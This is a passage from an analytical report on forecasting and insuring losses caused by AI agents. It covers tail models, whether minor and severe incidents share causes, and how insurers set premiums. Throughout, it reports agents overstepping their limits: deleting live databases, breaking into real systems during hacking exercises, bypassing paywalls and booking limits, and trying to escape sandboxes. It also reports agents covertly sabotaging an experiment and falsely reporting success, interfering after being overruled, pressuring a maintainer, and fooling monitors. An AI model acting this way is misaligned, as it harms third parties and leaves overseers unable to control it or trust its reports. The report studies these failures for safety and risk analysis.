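Peaks over threshold uses past losses to estimate the probability of larger ones, assuming that the same process produces both. That assumption fails when an agent is given more access. Suppose the invented fleet's agents pay bills from accounts that never hold more than $50,000. No loss can exceed that amount, so a model fitted to the records may estimate a negative shape parameter and a maximum loss near $50,000. If the operator then connects the agents to accounts holding $5 million, the old losses still imply the old maximum, no matter how many were recorded.

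Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that an agent's autonomy directly affects both how often claims arise and how large they are. The same model may pose a modest risk when it drafts text under constant supervision and a much greater one inside a payment system. Years of data from the drafting work would give a precise estimate of losses from drafting, but that estimate would not apply to the payment system.

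The records become more useful if the operator notes how much the agent could have lost each time. An analyst can then model the share of that amount lost in an incident and apply it to larger accounts. Scaling losses in direct proportion to account size may overstate them, though. Wheatley and colleagues found that the largest breaches were only about 4.6 times as large at companies with ten times the market value, and that they stopped growing with market value above $10 billion.

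The method also fails when an agent gets a new kind of access. The operator can't use a calendar agent's mistakes to estimate what share of a bank balance it would lose, and has to work from scenarios instead. When only the balance changes, the operator can learn from how past losses ended. If several ended because the account was empty, the operator should expect similar incidents to grow with the balance. A larger balance may matter less if an approval step stopped the losses while most of the money was still there.

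## Whether severe incidents come from the same failures as minor ones

An operator with thousands of $20 incidents and a handful of expensive ones can learn about the expensive ones from the cheap ones only if both come from the same failure modes. A failure mode is the way something goes wrong, regardless of how much harm it does. For example, "deleted data to clear an error without asking" is the same failure mode whether the data was a temporary file or a list of every customer.

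The rate of severe incidents is a sum over failure modes:

severe incidents per month = sum over modes of (incidents of that mode per month × chance that one of them turns severe)

An incident counts as severe if it costs more than some fixed amount that the operator chooses. Suppose that two modes, A and B, account for 901 of the invented fleet's 1,000 monthly incidents, and leave the other 99 aside:

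| Failure mode | Incidents a month | Chance of turning severe | Severe incidents a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 |
| B | 1 | 1 in 5 | 0.20 |
| Both | 901 | | 0.29 |

Cutting mode A by 90% would remove 90% of these incidents but only 28% of the severe ones. The same cut to mode B would barely change the total but would remove 62% of the severe incidents.

An incident's chance of turning severe depends heavily on the agent's access. Mode A's 1 in 10,000 might be the product of a 1 in 100 chance that the agent can reach something valuable, a 1 in 10 chance that nothing stops it in time, and a 1 in 10 chance that nobody can undo the damage. If the operator connects more agents to live databases and the first of these chances rises to 1 in 10, mode A's chance of turning severe rises to 1 in 1,000. The fleet then has 1.1 severe incidents a month instead of 0.29, with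 no change in the total number of incidents, and mode A's share of the severe ones rises from 31% to 82%. So whether severe incidents come mostly from the same failures as minor ones can depend on what the agents are allowed to access, even when the failure modes stay the same.

These chances also take a long time to measure. By the rule of three, showing that mode A turns severe in fewer than 1 in 10,000 incidents would take nearly three years of records, or 30,000 mode-A incidents, with none severe.

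### Heinrich's triangle

Safety engineers have argued about whether severe accidents have the same causes as minor ones since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich of the American insurer Travelers published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Heinrich estimated that of 330 similar accidents to the same worker, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major one. Safety trainers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many managers have concluded from it that they can prevent deaths by preventing cuts and bruises. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) reports that the records behind the numbers are not available, so nobody can check them.

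The triangle conflates the claim that the ratio of minor to major accidents is fixed with the claim that minor and major accidents have the same causes. Neither implies the other. In the invented fleet, the ratio of incidents to severe incidents is about 3,100 to 1 and would hold as long as nothing changed, even though most severe incidents come from a mode that causes almost none of the minor ones. After a 90% cut in mode A, the ratio would be about 435 to 1. Conversely, worn-out boots could cause falls on both pavements and roofs, but the ratio of bruises to deaths would be very different in the two places.

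Wright and van der Schaaf (2004), in *Accident versus near miss causation*, argue that earlier researchers had confused the two claims and so had never properly tested the second. They tested it by dividing British railway incidents into those that killed or injured someone, those that only did damage, and near misses, then comparing how often each of 21 types of cause appeared in each group. Only three of the 21 differed significantly, which they took as qualified support for a common cause.

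If the study used the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 21 comparisons should have come out significant by chance, so the three differences are not very strong evidence. But a comparison with too few cases can miss a real difference. The types of cause were also fairly general, which makes it more likely that a derailment and a near miss would share one.

In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) used records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that sites with more of the less serious injuries were more likely to have a death later. This is good evidence that minor injuries can identify a dangerous workplace. It is weaker evidence that minor injuries and deaths share causes, since a badly run mine could have both more slips on wet floors and more roof collapses, and drying the floors would not prevent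 the collapses.

Evidence against a common cause comes from studies of which minor injuries could have been much worse. *Preventing Serious Injuries and Fatalities* (Martin and Black, 2015) describes a study of seven large companies in which about 21% of the less serious injuries had the potential to be serious or fatal. A company could therefore halve its injuries without preventing any of the dangerous ones. However, whether an injury could have been worse is a judgement, and people who know how accidents usually end may find it hard to imagine them ending differently.

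The results are compatible. A workplace's minor accidents can predict severe ones because both reflect how well the workplace is run, even though most minor accidents are of types that never kill anyone. For agents, the equivalent of a badly run mine might be a badly trained model or an operator who grants permissions too freely.

### Deletions that look alike

In April 2026 an agent took nine seconds to delete the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool running on Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was working on a routine task. When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had been trying to fix a mismatch in its credentials and should have asked first. It had reportedly ignored a rule against destructive actions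 without explicit permission.

During the 30-hour outage, rental companies could not see their customers' records and bookings. Crane said three months of reservations were gone, but PocketOS recovered its data two days later. An analyst would have graded the same agent failure as the loss of a company's most important records on the first day and as a weekend of disruption on the third.

The coding agent that deleted another company's live infrastructure and the one that reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails seem to have failed in much the same way. All three agents had permission to destroy something and used it without a proper check. The harm depended mostly on what they could reach and whether a copy survived, which suggests that, at least for this failure mode, minor deletions are evidence about severe ones.

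But different failures can lead to the same act. In one of the 2026 incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records because it mistook the company for the fictional target of a hacking exercise. An analyst who coded both this case and PocketOS as "deletion" would be grouping a mistake about the target with a destructive shortcut. A confirmation prompt might have prevented the PocketOS deletion, while the hacking exercise needed a clear statement of which systems were part of it.

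A small experiment comes closer to measuring the chance that one failure turns severe. Aikido Security recreated an incident at an Australian gym, using a mock booking site and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) reports that in 9 of 10 runs the agent got past the limit on how far ahead members could book. In two runs it went on to cancel another member's confirmed booking, and in one of those it expressed regret.

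The site never checked whether a booking belonged to the person cancelling it. If it had, the agent might have broken the booking limit just as often, but it could not have cancelled a stranger's place so easily. Because there were only ten runs, the chance of the worse outcome could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Still, an operator could estimate the chance of a severe outcome much faster by running the same kind of test a few hundred times on its own systems than by waiting for real incidents.

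### Anthropic's minor and severe cases

Anthropic has published both minor and severe cases involving the same family of models. The minor ones come from its October 9, 2026 report on unintended actions in evaluations and internal use. Besides the server commands and the sensitive form described earlier, the report includes cases in which Claude accessed data without the required token or payment, and cases in which it bypassed the limits of a web-fetching tool.

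In one of these cases, Claude retrieved total vote counts from the state of Georgia, which are public but normally cost money in that form (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*). It did not open or change any voter registration records. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026).

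The severe cases are the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its transcripts between July and September. Claude was doing hacking exercises built by an outside partner, in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's computers. A mistake in the setup had left the exercises connected to the real internet. Anthropic describes what followed:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.
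- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's account, then stopped when it realised that the account was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Both severe and minor incidents include agents that worked around an obstacle instead of giving up. The vote counts required a fee, and someone's security measures protected the hidden data. Anthropic has not reported an agent with a purpose of its own in either group. Claude went too far in trying to complete the tasks it had been given.

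Much else differed between the severe and minor cases. The severe runs were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, and each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The prompts stated that there was no internet access but not which systems were off limits. The minor cases arose in tasks that involved looking for material online, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). Pressing on too hard may lead an agent to obtain data it should have paid for if it is looking up election results, or to enter a stranger's database if it is carrying out a cyberattack.

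One event can also have several plausible causes. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and it now names two model failures: biased reasoning, in which Claude explained away evidence that the internet was real, and recklessness, in which it kept working on the task even when this could do harm.

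The configuration error gave Claude internet access but does not explain why Claude attacked what it found there, so the error is better treated as part of the access than as the failure mode. In the UK AISI test that Anthropic assessed, the internet access was deliberate, and Mythos 5 still went beyond the permitted scope.

The evidence for biased reasoning comes partly from experiments in which Anthropic edited what a model could see and restarted it partway through the original transcript. Adding evidence that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs of its tools one at a time, without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

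Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which makes such hints a promising remedy for Opus 4.7. Even fairly strong evidence that it was doing real damage did not stop Mythos 5, so the four break-ins don't all share a single failure mode.

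Anthropic considers the break-ins more severe instances of problems it already knew about, rather than "a new kind of misalignment". Its earlier examples include Claude Fable 5 talking itself into fixing prices in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials. This supports the idea that minor cases can be early signs of severe ones. But Anthropic applied the label "recklessness" after seeing how the incidents ended, and the label is broad enough to fit almost any agent that does harm while trying to finish a task. METR is investigating the four incidents independently, which should help.

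### Whether mild failures predicted the severe ones

The same assessment contains data that allow a better test, although Anthropic did not present them for this purpose. During training, models sometimes recognise a rule and then justify not following it. Anthropic used a classifier to find such episodes and sorted those from Mythos 5 by the model's excuse. The most common excuse was that the tests would not check (42.1%), followed by manufactured reasons to give up (18.6%), guesses at what the answer key contained (15.5%) and loopholes in the wording of the rules (12.7%). Only 0.5% relied on the claim that the situation wasn't real.

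In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation in 76% of the runs where it did something severely harmful. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people it was dealing with as bots or actors. This kind of excuse was almost absent from the mild cases.

An engineer who worked through the mild cases in order of frequency would have spent months on models that cheat on unchecked tests, and would have reached "this isn't real" only near the end. Comparing a hacking exercise with ordinary coding tasks isn't entirely fair, because the exercise is much more likely to make a model think everything is fake. The model was also right about that in both settings, since both were simulations. But the difference is so large that the mix of failures almost certainly changed with severity here.

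Comparing models gives a similar result. Late in training, the classifier flagged mild biased reasoning in 2.0% of Mythos 5's episodes and 2.5% of Mythos 5.1's. Anthropic also tested both models on 12 separate scenarios designed to bring out severe biased reasoning. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Mythos 5.1 did much better on these scenarios despite its slightly higher rate of mild cases. Anthropic concludes that it is "unclear how closely" mild and severe biased reasoning are related.

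Anthropic also measured two kinds of overreach in eight models. One was trying to escape a sandbox, an isolated test environment, during ordinary coding work. The other was doing something severely harmful in the hacking exercise, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system.

| Model | Tried to leave the sandbox | Did something severely harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
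| Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the less serious behaviour and the more serious one is exactly zero, where 1 means the models come in the same order in both columns and −1 means opposite orders. Eight models are too few to settle whether one behaviour predicts the other, since the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7, and Anthropic has reservations about ranking models by these scores. Still, Mythos 5.1's perfect record in the sandbox would have been a poor guide to its result in the other column.

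An experiment on training suggests the opposite. Anthropic suspected that models become reckless when their training tasks can be solved by cheating, because the training then rewards them for getting a result by any means. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks that Anthropic had identified as flawed in this way. They then put it in a simplified simulation of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. This model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's regular models never did.

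This experiment is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed one thing and severe behaviour appeared. Cheating on a coding test is a very minor failure, but fixing the tasks that reward it may prevent some serious attacks. However, the researchers used a high concentration of bad tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much a few flawed tasks contribute in normal training. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

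Another experiment found that training can also reduce severe failures. Anthropic continued training a half-trained Mythos 5 with more tasks that are impossible by design, rewarding the model only for accepting failure. Its average score for biased reasoning on the 12 scenarios was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

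Together, these results resemble those from the mines. Mild and severe failures can both come from the same flawed training, so improving the training may reduce both. But that doesn't mean an operator can estimate the rate of severe failures from the rate of mild ones.

### Whether sabotage is a separate failure mode

All of these failures involve an agent trying too hard to do its job. Some researchers worry more about an agent that deliberately works against the people it is supposed to serve. Anthropic drew this distinction in a 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, its term for the risk that models act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. Anthropic left lesser problems, such as flattery and cheating on coding tests, out of the report.

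The argument for treating sabotage separately is that a saboteur has no reason to make small mistakes. It would do ordinary work well to gain trust and access, and save its harmful actions for occasions when they mattered. Counts of minor mishaps would then not reveal it. They might even be misleading, since a more capable model makes fewer careless errors but would also be better at sabotage.

In the formula, sabotage would be a mode with a very low frequency and a chance close to 1 of turning severe. If it happened once in ten years in the invented fleet, it would add only 3% to the number of severe incidents. But if that one incident caused 100 times the loss of a typical severe one, it would account for about three quarters of all severe losses, and eliminating modes A and B would not prevent it.

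However, sabotage might well have minor forms. An agent that secretly undermined an important project would probably undermine some unimportant ones too, perhaps clumsily enough for someone to notice. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this from simulations.

In their scenario, an agent working on a fictional research project at an AI company has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project's leader has overruled it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled the essential part of the experiment, let the experiment run for three hours and reported success. It admitted this only when the leader asked pointed questions about whether anything had changed.

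Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the work covertly in 11 of its 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in 1. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, but many of them interfered openly, blocking or altering the experiment without permission and telling the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11.

Open interference, the milder failure, was a poor predictor of covert sabotage. Opus 4.6 interfered openly in more runs than Gemini 3.1 Pro (13 against 8), but never covertly. This is limited evidence for treating covert sabotage as a separate failure mode. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on certain models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another version might have led a different model to sabotage. A model with no sabotage in 20 runs could still have a sabotage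 rate of up to about 14%. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had seen no evidence of agents deliberately acting against their operators in this way outside experiments. Lynch and colleagues now mention one case that they regard as a real-world warning sign. After a volunteer who maintains a popular piece of software rejected an agent's contribution, the agent openly published an attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

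Monitoring by AI companies has found a lot of overreach but little that looks like sabotage. In the break-ins, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide evidence. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarizes part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception among the monitoring's findings. OpenAI's monitor has not found a real case at its highest level. METR's catalogue includes five cases in which an agent took steps that could have fooled a careful user, but these involved cheating or overreach on a task rather than a hidden long-term aim.

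How reassuring this is depends on whether the monitors would recognise sabotage, and the break-ins give two reasons for doubt. The Anthropic monitor that flagged only about 1% of the actions in one incident was reading Mythos 5's reasoning, and it classed the activity as permitted because the model claimed to be in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50% of them. The monitor did catch the internal research model, but probably only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. A deliberate saboteur would write more convincing excuses and would not disclose the harm.

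The absence of findings is therefore decent evidence against frequent, careless sabotage but weak evidence against rare, careful sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low, and argues separately that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. A fall in minor incidents would mainly support the first argument.

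### How an operator could test for a common cause

An operator with its own records can check whether its minor and severe incidents have the same causes:

1. Write the list of failure modes before reading the incidents. Two failures belong to different modes if they would need different fixes.
2. Draw incidents from every level of severity, including near misses, and find them all in the same way.
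3. Cut each transcript off just after the failure, so that reviewers can't see what it cost.
4. Have two people assign a mode to each incident independently, and check how often they agree.
5. Record separately what the agent could reach, what might have stopped it and whether anyone could undo the damage.
6. Compare the mix of modes at different levels of severity, among agents with similar access.

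The list of failure modes has to come first because the answer depends on how broad the modes are. A mode as broad as "went too far" would cover nearly all incidents and make it look certain that severe and minor ones share a cause, while no incidents would match if each had its own mode.

Hiding an incident's outcome from reviewers matters because people investigate disasters more thoroughly. Anthropic spent weeks investigating the break-ins, rerunning the models and examining their internal activity, and this changed its explanation. Nobody does that for a $20 loss. If severe incidents get a deep investigation and minor ones get a label from a drop-down menu, their causes will look different even when they are the same. Reviewers should spend about the same time on each incident.

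If users report the severe incidents and a monitor finds the minor ones, the mix of failures will differ between the two groups simply because users and monitors detect different things.

Differences in what agents can access can also distort the comparison between minor and severe incidents. Suppose deletions are 10% of incidents among the invented fleet's calendar agents and 60% among its database agents. If most minor incidents come from calendar agents and all severe ones from database agents, deletions will seem characteristic of severe incidents, even if they make up the same share of minor and severe incidents among the database agents. Comparing agents with similar access avoids this error.

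To judge whether a difference between severe and minor incidents could be due to chance, an analyst can shuffle the severity labels among the incidents thousands of times and count how often the shuffled data show a difference at least as large as the real one. The analyst should treat incidents from one faulty update as a single observation and shuffle them together.

An analyst can quickly detect a large difference between the mix of failures behind severe incidents and the mix behind minor ones. With modes A and B, the invented fleet would have about seven severe incidents in two years, about five of them from mode B. If severe incidents had the same mix as the rest, the chance of finding two or more from mode B would be about 1 in 39,000. Smaller differences take far longer to detect. If a mode caused 20% of minor incidents and 40% of severe ones, the analyst would need around 36 severe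 incidents to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take ten years at the invented fleet's rate.

Moderately expensive incidents can give an earlier indication of whether severe incidents come from the same failures as minor ones. The invented fleet has 120 incidents a year that cost more than $10,000, so it would have 36 of them in under four months. If the mix of failure modes is the same at $20, $1,000 and $10,000, the operator has some reason to expect it to be the same at $500,000. If the mix shifts steadily as cost rises, the modes whose share grows deserve attention first, even if they cause few incidents overall.

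Near misses help in the same way if someone asks what would have happened without the safeguard. An operator can also replay minor incidents in a copy of its systems, giving the agent wider access each time, and count how many become severe. This could measure the second factor in the formula directly, before real agents get the wider access.

A failure mode that has never occurred will not appear in this comparison. For sabotage, an operator has to rely on staged tests like those of Lynch and colleagues, and on access limits that work regardless of the agent's aims.

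## How insurers price agent losses

An operator can pay an insurer to cover some of its agents' losses. The insurer has to settle on one price, however uncertain the number and size of those losses are. It starts with expected claims, which are the expected number of claims multiplied by their expected cost. It adds a charge for uncertainty, because claims may turn out much higher than expected and the insurer has to keep capital ready to pay them. Commissions, claims handling and profit take a share of the premium, so the insurer divides by what is left:

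premium = (number of claims × average cost + charge for uncertainty) / (1 − share for expenses and profit)

Suppose the operator of the invented fleet buys a policy with a deductible of $10,000, which is the part of each loss that the operator bears itself. The insurer pays the rest of any loss, up to a total loss of $1 million. The fleet has 120 incidents a year above $10,000. The insurer's average payment would be about $25,000 if the tail has a shape of 0.2 and about $60,000 if the shape is 0.8. With a charge of $1.5 million for uncertainty and a 25% share for expenses and profit, the yearly premium is

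- ($3 million + $1.5 million) / 0.75 = $6 million for the lighter tail;
- ($7.2 million + $1.5 million) / 0.75 = $11.6 million for the heavier one.

That is 5 or 10 cents per session, and a record of 36 large losses would be consistent with either shape.

The $1.5 million is invented too, but insurers have ways to calculate such a charge. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use this formula:

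premium = (1 + *θ*) × expected claims + *λ* × CVaR₉₅

CVaR₉₅ is the average cost of claims in the worst 5% of cases, *θ* is a general markup, and *λ* sets how much the insurer charges for those worst cases. For example, one hypothetical customer costs the insurer $10,000 every year, while another costs $1 million in one year out of 100 and nothing in the rest. Both cost $10,000 a year on average, but the average over the worst 5% of years is $10,000 for the first and $200,000 for the second. With *θ* at 30% and *λ* at 10%, the first customer pays $14,000 and the second pays $33,000.

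The expected number of claims depends on exposure, which insurers rarely measure directly. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article by Joerg Proeve, an adviser to insurers, reports that insurers price standard policies for technology companies on revenue, headcount, sector and past claims. Trout and colleagues would prefer to base premiums on AI use, which model providers would report automatically, as devices in commercial vehicles send driving data to motor insurers. Premiums could then reflect growth in use during the policy year. If a customer's use grows steadily to four times its starting level over the year, the insurer covers more than twice as many sessions as it would have if use had stayed constant.

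### What claims records leave out

Deductibles save insurers from processing $20 claims and give customers a reason to prevent losses. They also keep small losses out of the insurer's data. Of the invented fleet's 12,000 incidents a year, 11,880 fall below the $10,000 deductible and never become claims, so the insurer would not notice if the number of these small incidents doubled.

The number of claims can also fall without any improvement in safety. If the insurer raises the deductible from $10,000 to $25,000, the heavier-tailed version of the invented fleet goes from 120 claims a year to about 67. Policy limits obscure the size of large losses, so a $7.25 million loss appears in the payment records as $990,000. An analyst who combines claims from several policies needs to know the deductible and limit on each one, and should use the full loss where the insurer recorded it.

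An insurer could ask customers to report smaller losses or share their logs, but Proeve points out that customers fear an insurer will use internal data against them in a coverage dispute. Insurers also have a reason not to look, because one that finds a weakness in a customer's system and fails to act on it may face a negligence claim.

### How much weight 40 claims deserve

A new insurance product has few claims, so insurers combine its claims data with outside information. Actuaries call the weight they give to a claims record its credibility. Under a common standard, a record gets full weight when it is large enough that the number of claims has a 90% chance of falling within 5% of its expected value.

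If claims are independent and an insurer expects *n* of them, the standard deviation is √*n*, and the number falls within 1.645 standard deviations of *n* about 90% of the time. The standard therefore requires 1.645 × √*n* to equal 0.05 × *n*, which gives

*n* = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

A smaller record gets a weight of

*Z* = √(*n* / 1,082)

and the insurer's estimate is

estimate = *Z* × own experience + (1 − *Z*) × outside information

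Suppose an insurer has sold 2,000 one-year policies for agents and received 40 claims, a rate of 2%, while related kinds of insurance suggest a rate of 1%. With 40 claims, *Z*, the weight given to the insurer's own rate, is about 19%. The estimated claim rate is then 0.19 × 2% + 0.81 × 1%, or about 1.2%.

This method has a serious weakness for a new product, because it doesn't account for how reliable the outside information is. Forty claims in 2,000 policies are consistent with a true rate between about 1.4% and 2.7%, so the outside figure of 1% looks wrong, yet the method gives it 81% of the weight. Another standard method, Bühlmann credibility, also accounts for how far off the outside figure might be. If the analyst assigns the 1% a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the insurer's own record gets 83% of the weight and the estimate rises to about 1.8%. That seems more sensible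 for agents, although the analyst has to judge how uncertain the outside figure is.

The 1,082 claims are also enough to estimate only how often claims occur. If the standard deviation of the cost per claim is three times the average, an equally reliable estimate of total cost takes ten times as many claims, or 10,820. At 120 claims a year, the invented fleet would take about nine years to produce 1,082 claims and 90 years to produce 10,820.

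Insurers can get outside information from related insurance, expert scenarios or tests. Trout and colleagues argue that many agent losses resemble familiar ones, since a customer harmed by bad financial advice or a data leak has much the same legal claim whether a person or an agent was responsible. This similarity helps insurers estimate the cost of a claim, but it helps much less with estimating how often agents cause one. Zhu points to cyber insurance, where insurers relied on scenarios and measures of exposure before they had a long history of claims.

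### Evaluation scores as substitute data

Trout and colleagues propose using tests to supply the missing frequencies. Performance evaluations would estimate how often an agent fails at realistic work, and red teaming would explore how much damage it could do. The results would apply to the current version of one customer's system, whereas claims come from older versions of many systems. An industry average would also not reflect differences between agents' permissions and safeguards.

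*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) works through an example that starts from a test score and ends with a sum of money. In a benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the time on copyright-related requests. The calculation rounds this to a power of ten and combines it with rough figures for how common such requests are, how often a failure leads to liability, how heavily people use the model and how much a case costs:

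10⁻² × 10⁻² × 10⁻³ × 10^6.5 × 10^4.5 = 10⁴

The expected liability is therefore about $10,000 a year. Just rounding 0.6% up to 1% raises it by two thirds. If each of the five inputs is typically off by a factor of three, their product is typically off by a factor of about 12, which is too imprecise to set a premium.

The same paper recommends treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds and adding a safety margin, as engineers do, because real use includes situations the benchmark doesn't cover. For agents, benchmark rates could also be too high, because some tests, like Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, deliberately provoke failures.

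Xu and colleagues propose a more detailed method. They score each action in a transcript for how irreversible it is, how much it could affect and several other features, then combine the scores with the customer's assets and the policy terms to estimate the expected claim. In a simulated portfolio where every customer paid the same price for the same product, the average pricing error was $17,700 per episode of work, and customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000. The new method reduced the average error to $569.

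Xu and colleagues used their own rules to calculate the losses that the prices had to match, which makes the improvement less impressive. Experts they asked to audit 300 of the resulting labels accepted 295 unchanged, which makes the rules plausible but doesn't validate them against claims. On 5,000 runs of a real coding agent, the risk score ranked a riskier run above a safer one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it is a weak basis for large differences in price.

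Proeve objects that insurers need a validated chain from a test score to the frequency of losses, then to their cost, and then to a whole portfolio. He has not seen anyone demonstrate one publicly. Insurance that pays out automatically on a weather reading works because everyone can check the reading, but how often a model makes things up depends on the test questions, the evaluator, the model version and the setting. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker that helps insurers buy their own insurance, shares some of these doubts. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) reports its finding that current evaluations were not designed for underwriting. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* adds a concern about models with restricted access, such as Claude Mythos Preview. If independent evaluators can't test a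 model, insurers may charge more because they are uncertain about its risk.

Some evaluators also sell the insurance. Trout and several co-authors disclose that they work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and then offers insurance. Of the four AI standards and frameworks they compare, only AIUC-1 requires minimum test scores. As a result, much of the substitute data could come from a company that profits from selling policies. Another seller, Armilla, also evaluates the systems it covers.

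Trout and colleagues reply that insurers have better incentives than ordinary auditors because an insurer pays when its assessment is wrong. That incentive applies only to whoever bears the loss. According to Proeve, AIUC sells its insurance on behalf of Beazley, a British insurer. In such arrangements, the insurer usually pays the claims and the seller earns a commission, so the seller's incentive depends on whether its pay falls when claims rise.

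An insurer could test directly whether scores predict claims by recording each customer's score at the start of a policy and comparing it with later claims. Suppose customers with good scores have a 1% chance of a claim each year and those with bad scores have a 2% chance. With 1,000 customers in each group, the insurer would expect 10 and 20 claims in the first year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would need more than two years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting even this doubling, and most of its customers would probably have changed models by then. Several insurers could get an answer sooner by pooling their data.

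### When one defect causes a thousand claims

Insurance normally works because one customer's losses are independent of another's. Accumulation is when a shared cause, such as a defect in a widely used model, instead produces many losses at once.

Suppose an invented insurer has 10,000 policyholders, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the claims are independent, it expects 100 a year with a standard deviation of 10. Now lower each policyholder's own chance to 0.9%, and add a 1% chance each year that a shared defect hits a tenth of the policyholders and causes a claim from each. The average is unchanged:

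90 + 1% × 1,000 = 100

The standard deviation rises tenfold, because almost all of the variation now comes from the defect:

√(89 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000²) ≈ 100

| | Independent claims | With a possible shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | About 100 |
| Claims in an ordinary year | About 100 | About 90 |
| Claims in a year as bad as 1 in 100 | About 123 | About 1,090 |

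An insurer relying on its own records would probably underestimate the risk. It has a 90% chance of going ten years without the defect, and over that time it would average 90 claims a year. It might conclude that it had overestimated the risk and cut its prices by 10%.

The risk of a shared defect costs money even in good years, because the insurer must hold capital against it. Suppose each claim costs $50,000, expected claims come to $500 per policyholder, and the insurer holds enough capital to survive a 1-in-100 year. It needs about $1.2 million beyond expected claims if claims are independent, and $49.5 million with the shared defect. If investors want a 10% annual return on that capital, the cost per policyholder is about $12 in the independent case and $495 with the defect, nearly as much as the expected claims.

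Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. With 100,000 independent policyholders, the standard deviation would shrink from 10% of the average to about 3%. With the shared defect, it would stay close to 100%. Xu and colleagues derive this as a general result. As a portfolio grows, the variance of the average claim per policyholder approaches

*q* × (1 − *q*) × (average claim with the defect − average claim without it)²

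where *q* is the chance of the defect. The number of policyholders does not appear in the formula.

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use through APIs. If the three had equal shares and the customers of the insurer in the example followed the market, each provider would serve about 2,700 of the 10,000 policyholders. To produce 1,000 claims at once, the defect would have to affect about 37% of one provider's customers. That share is high for a single defect, since customers give their agents different work and permissions, but the market is concentrated enough to make it possible.

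Providers have already sent unwanted changes to many customers at once. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and withdrew the update a week later. Other shared causes of loss don't involve a model provider. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce. A single court ruling could also expand the liability of thousands of companies at once.

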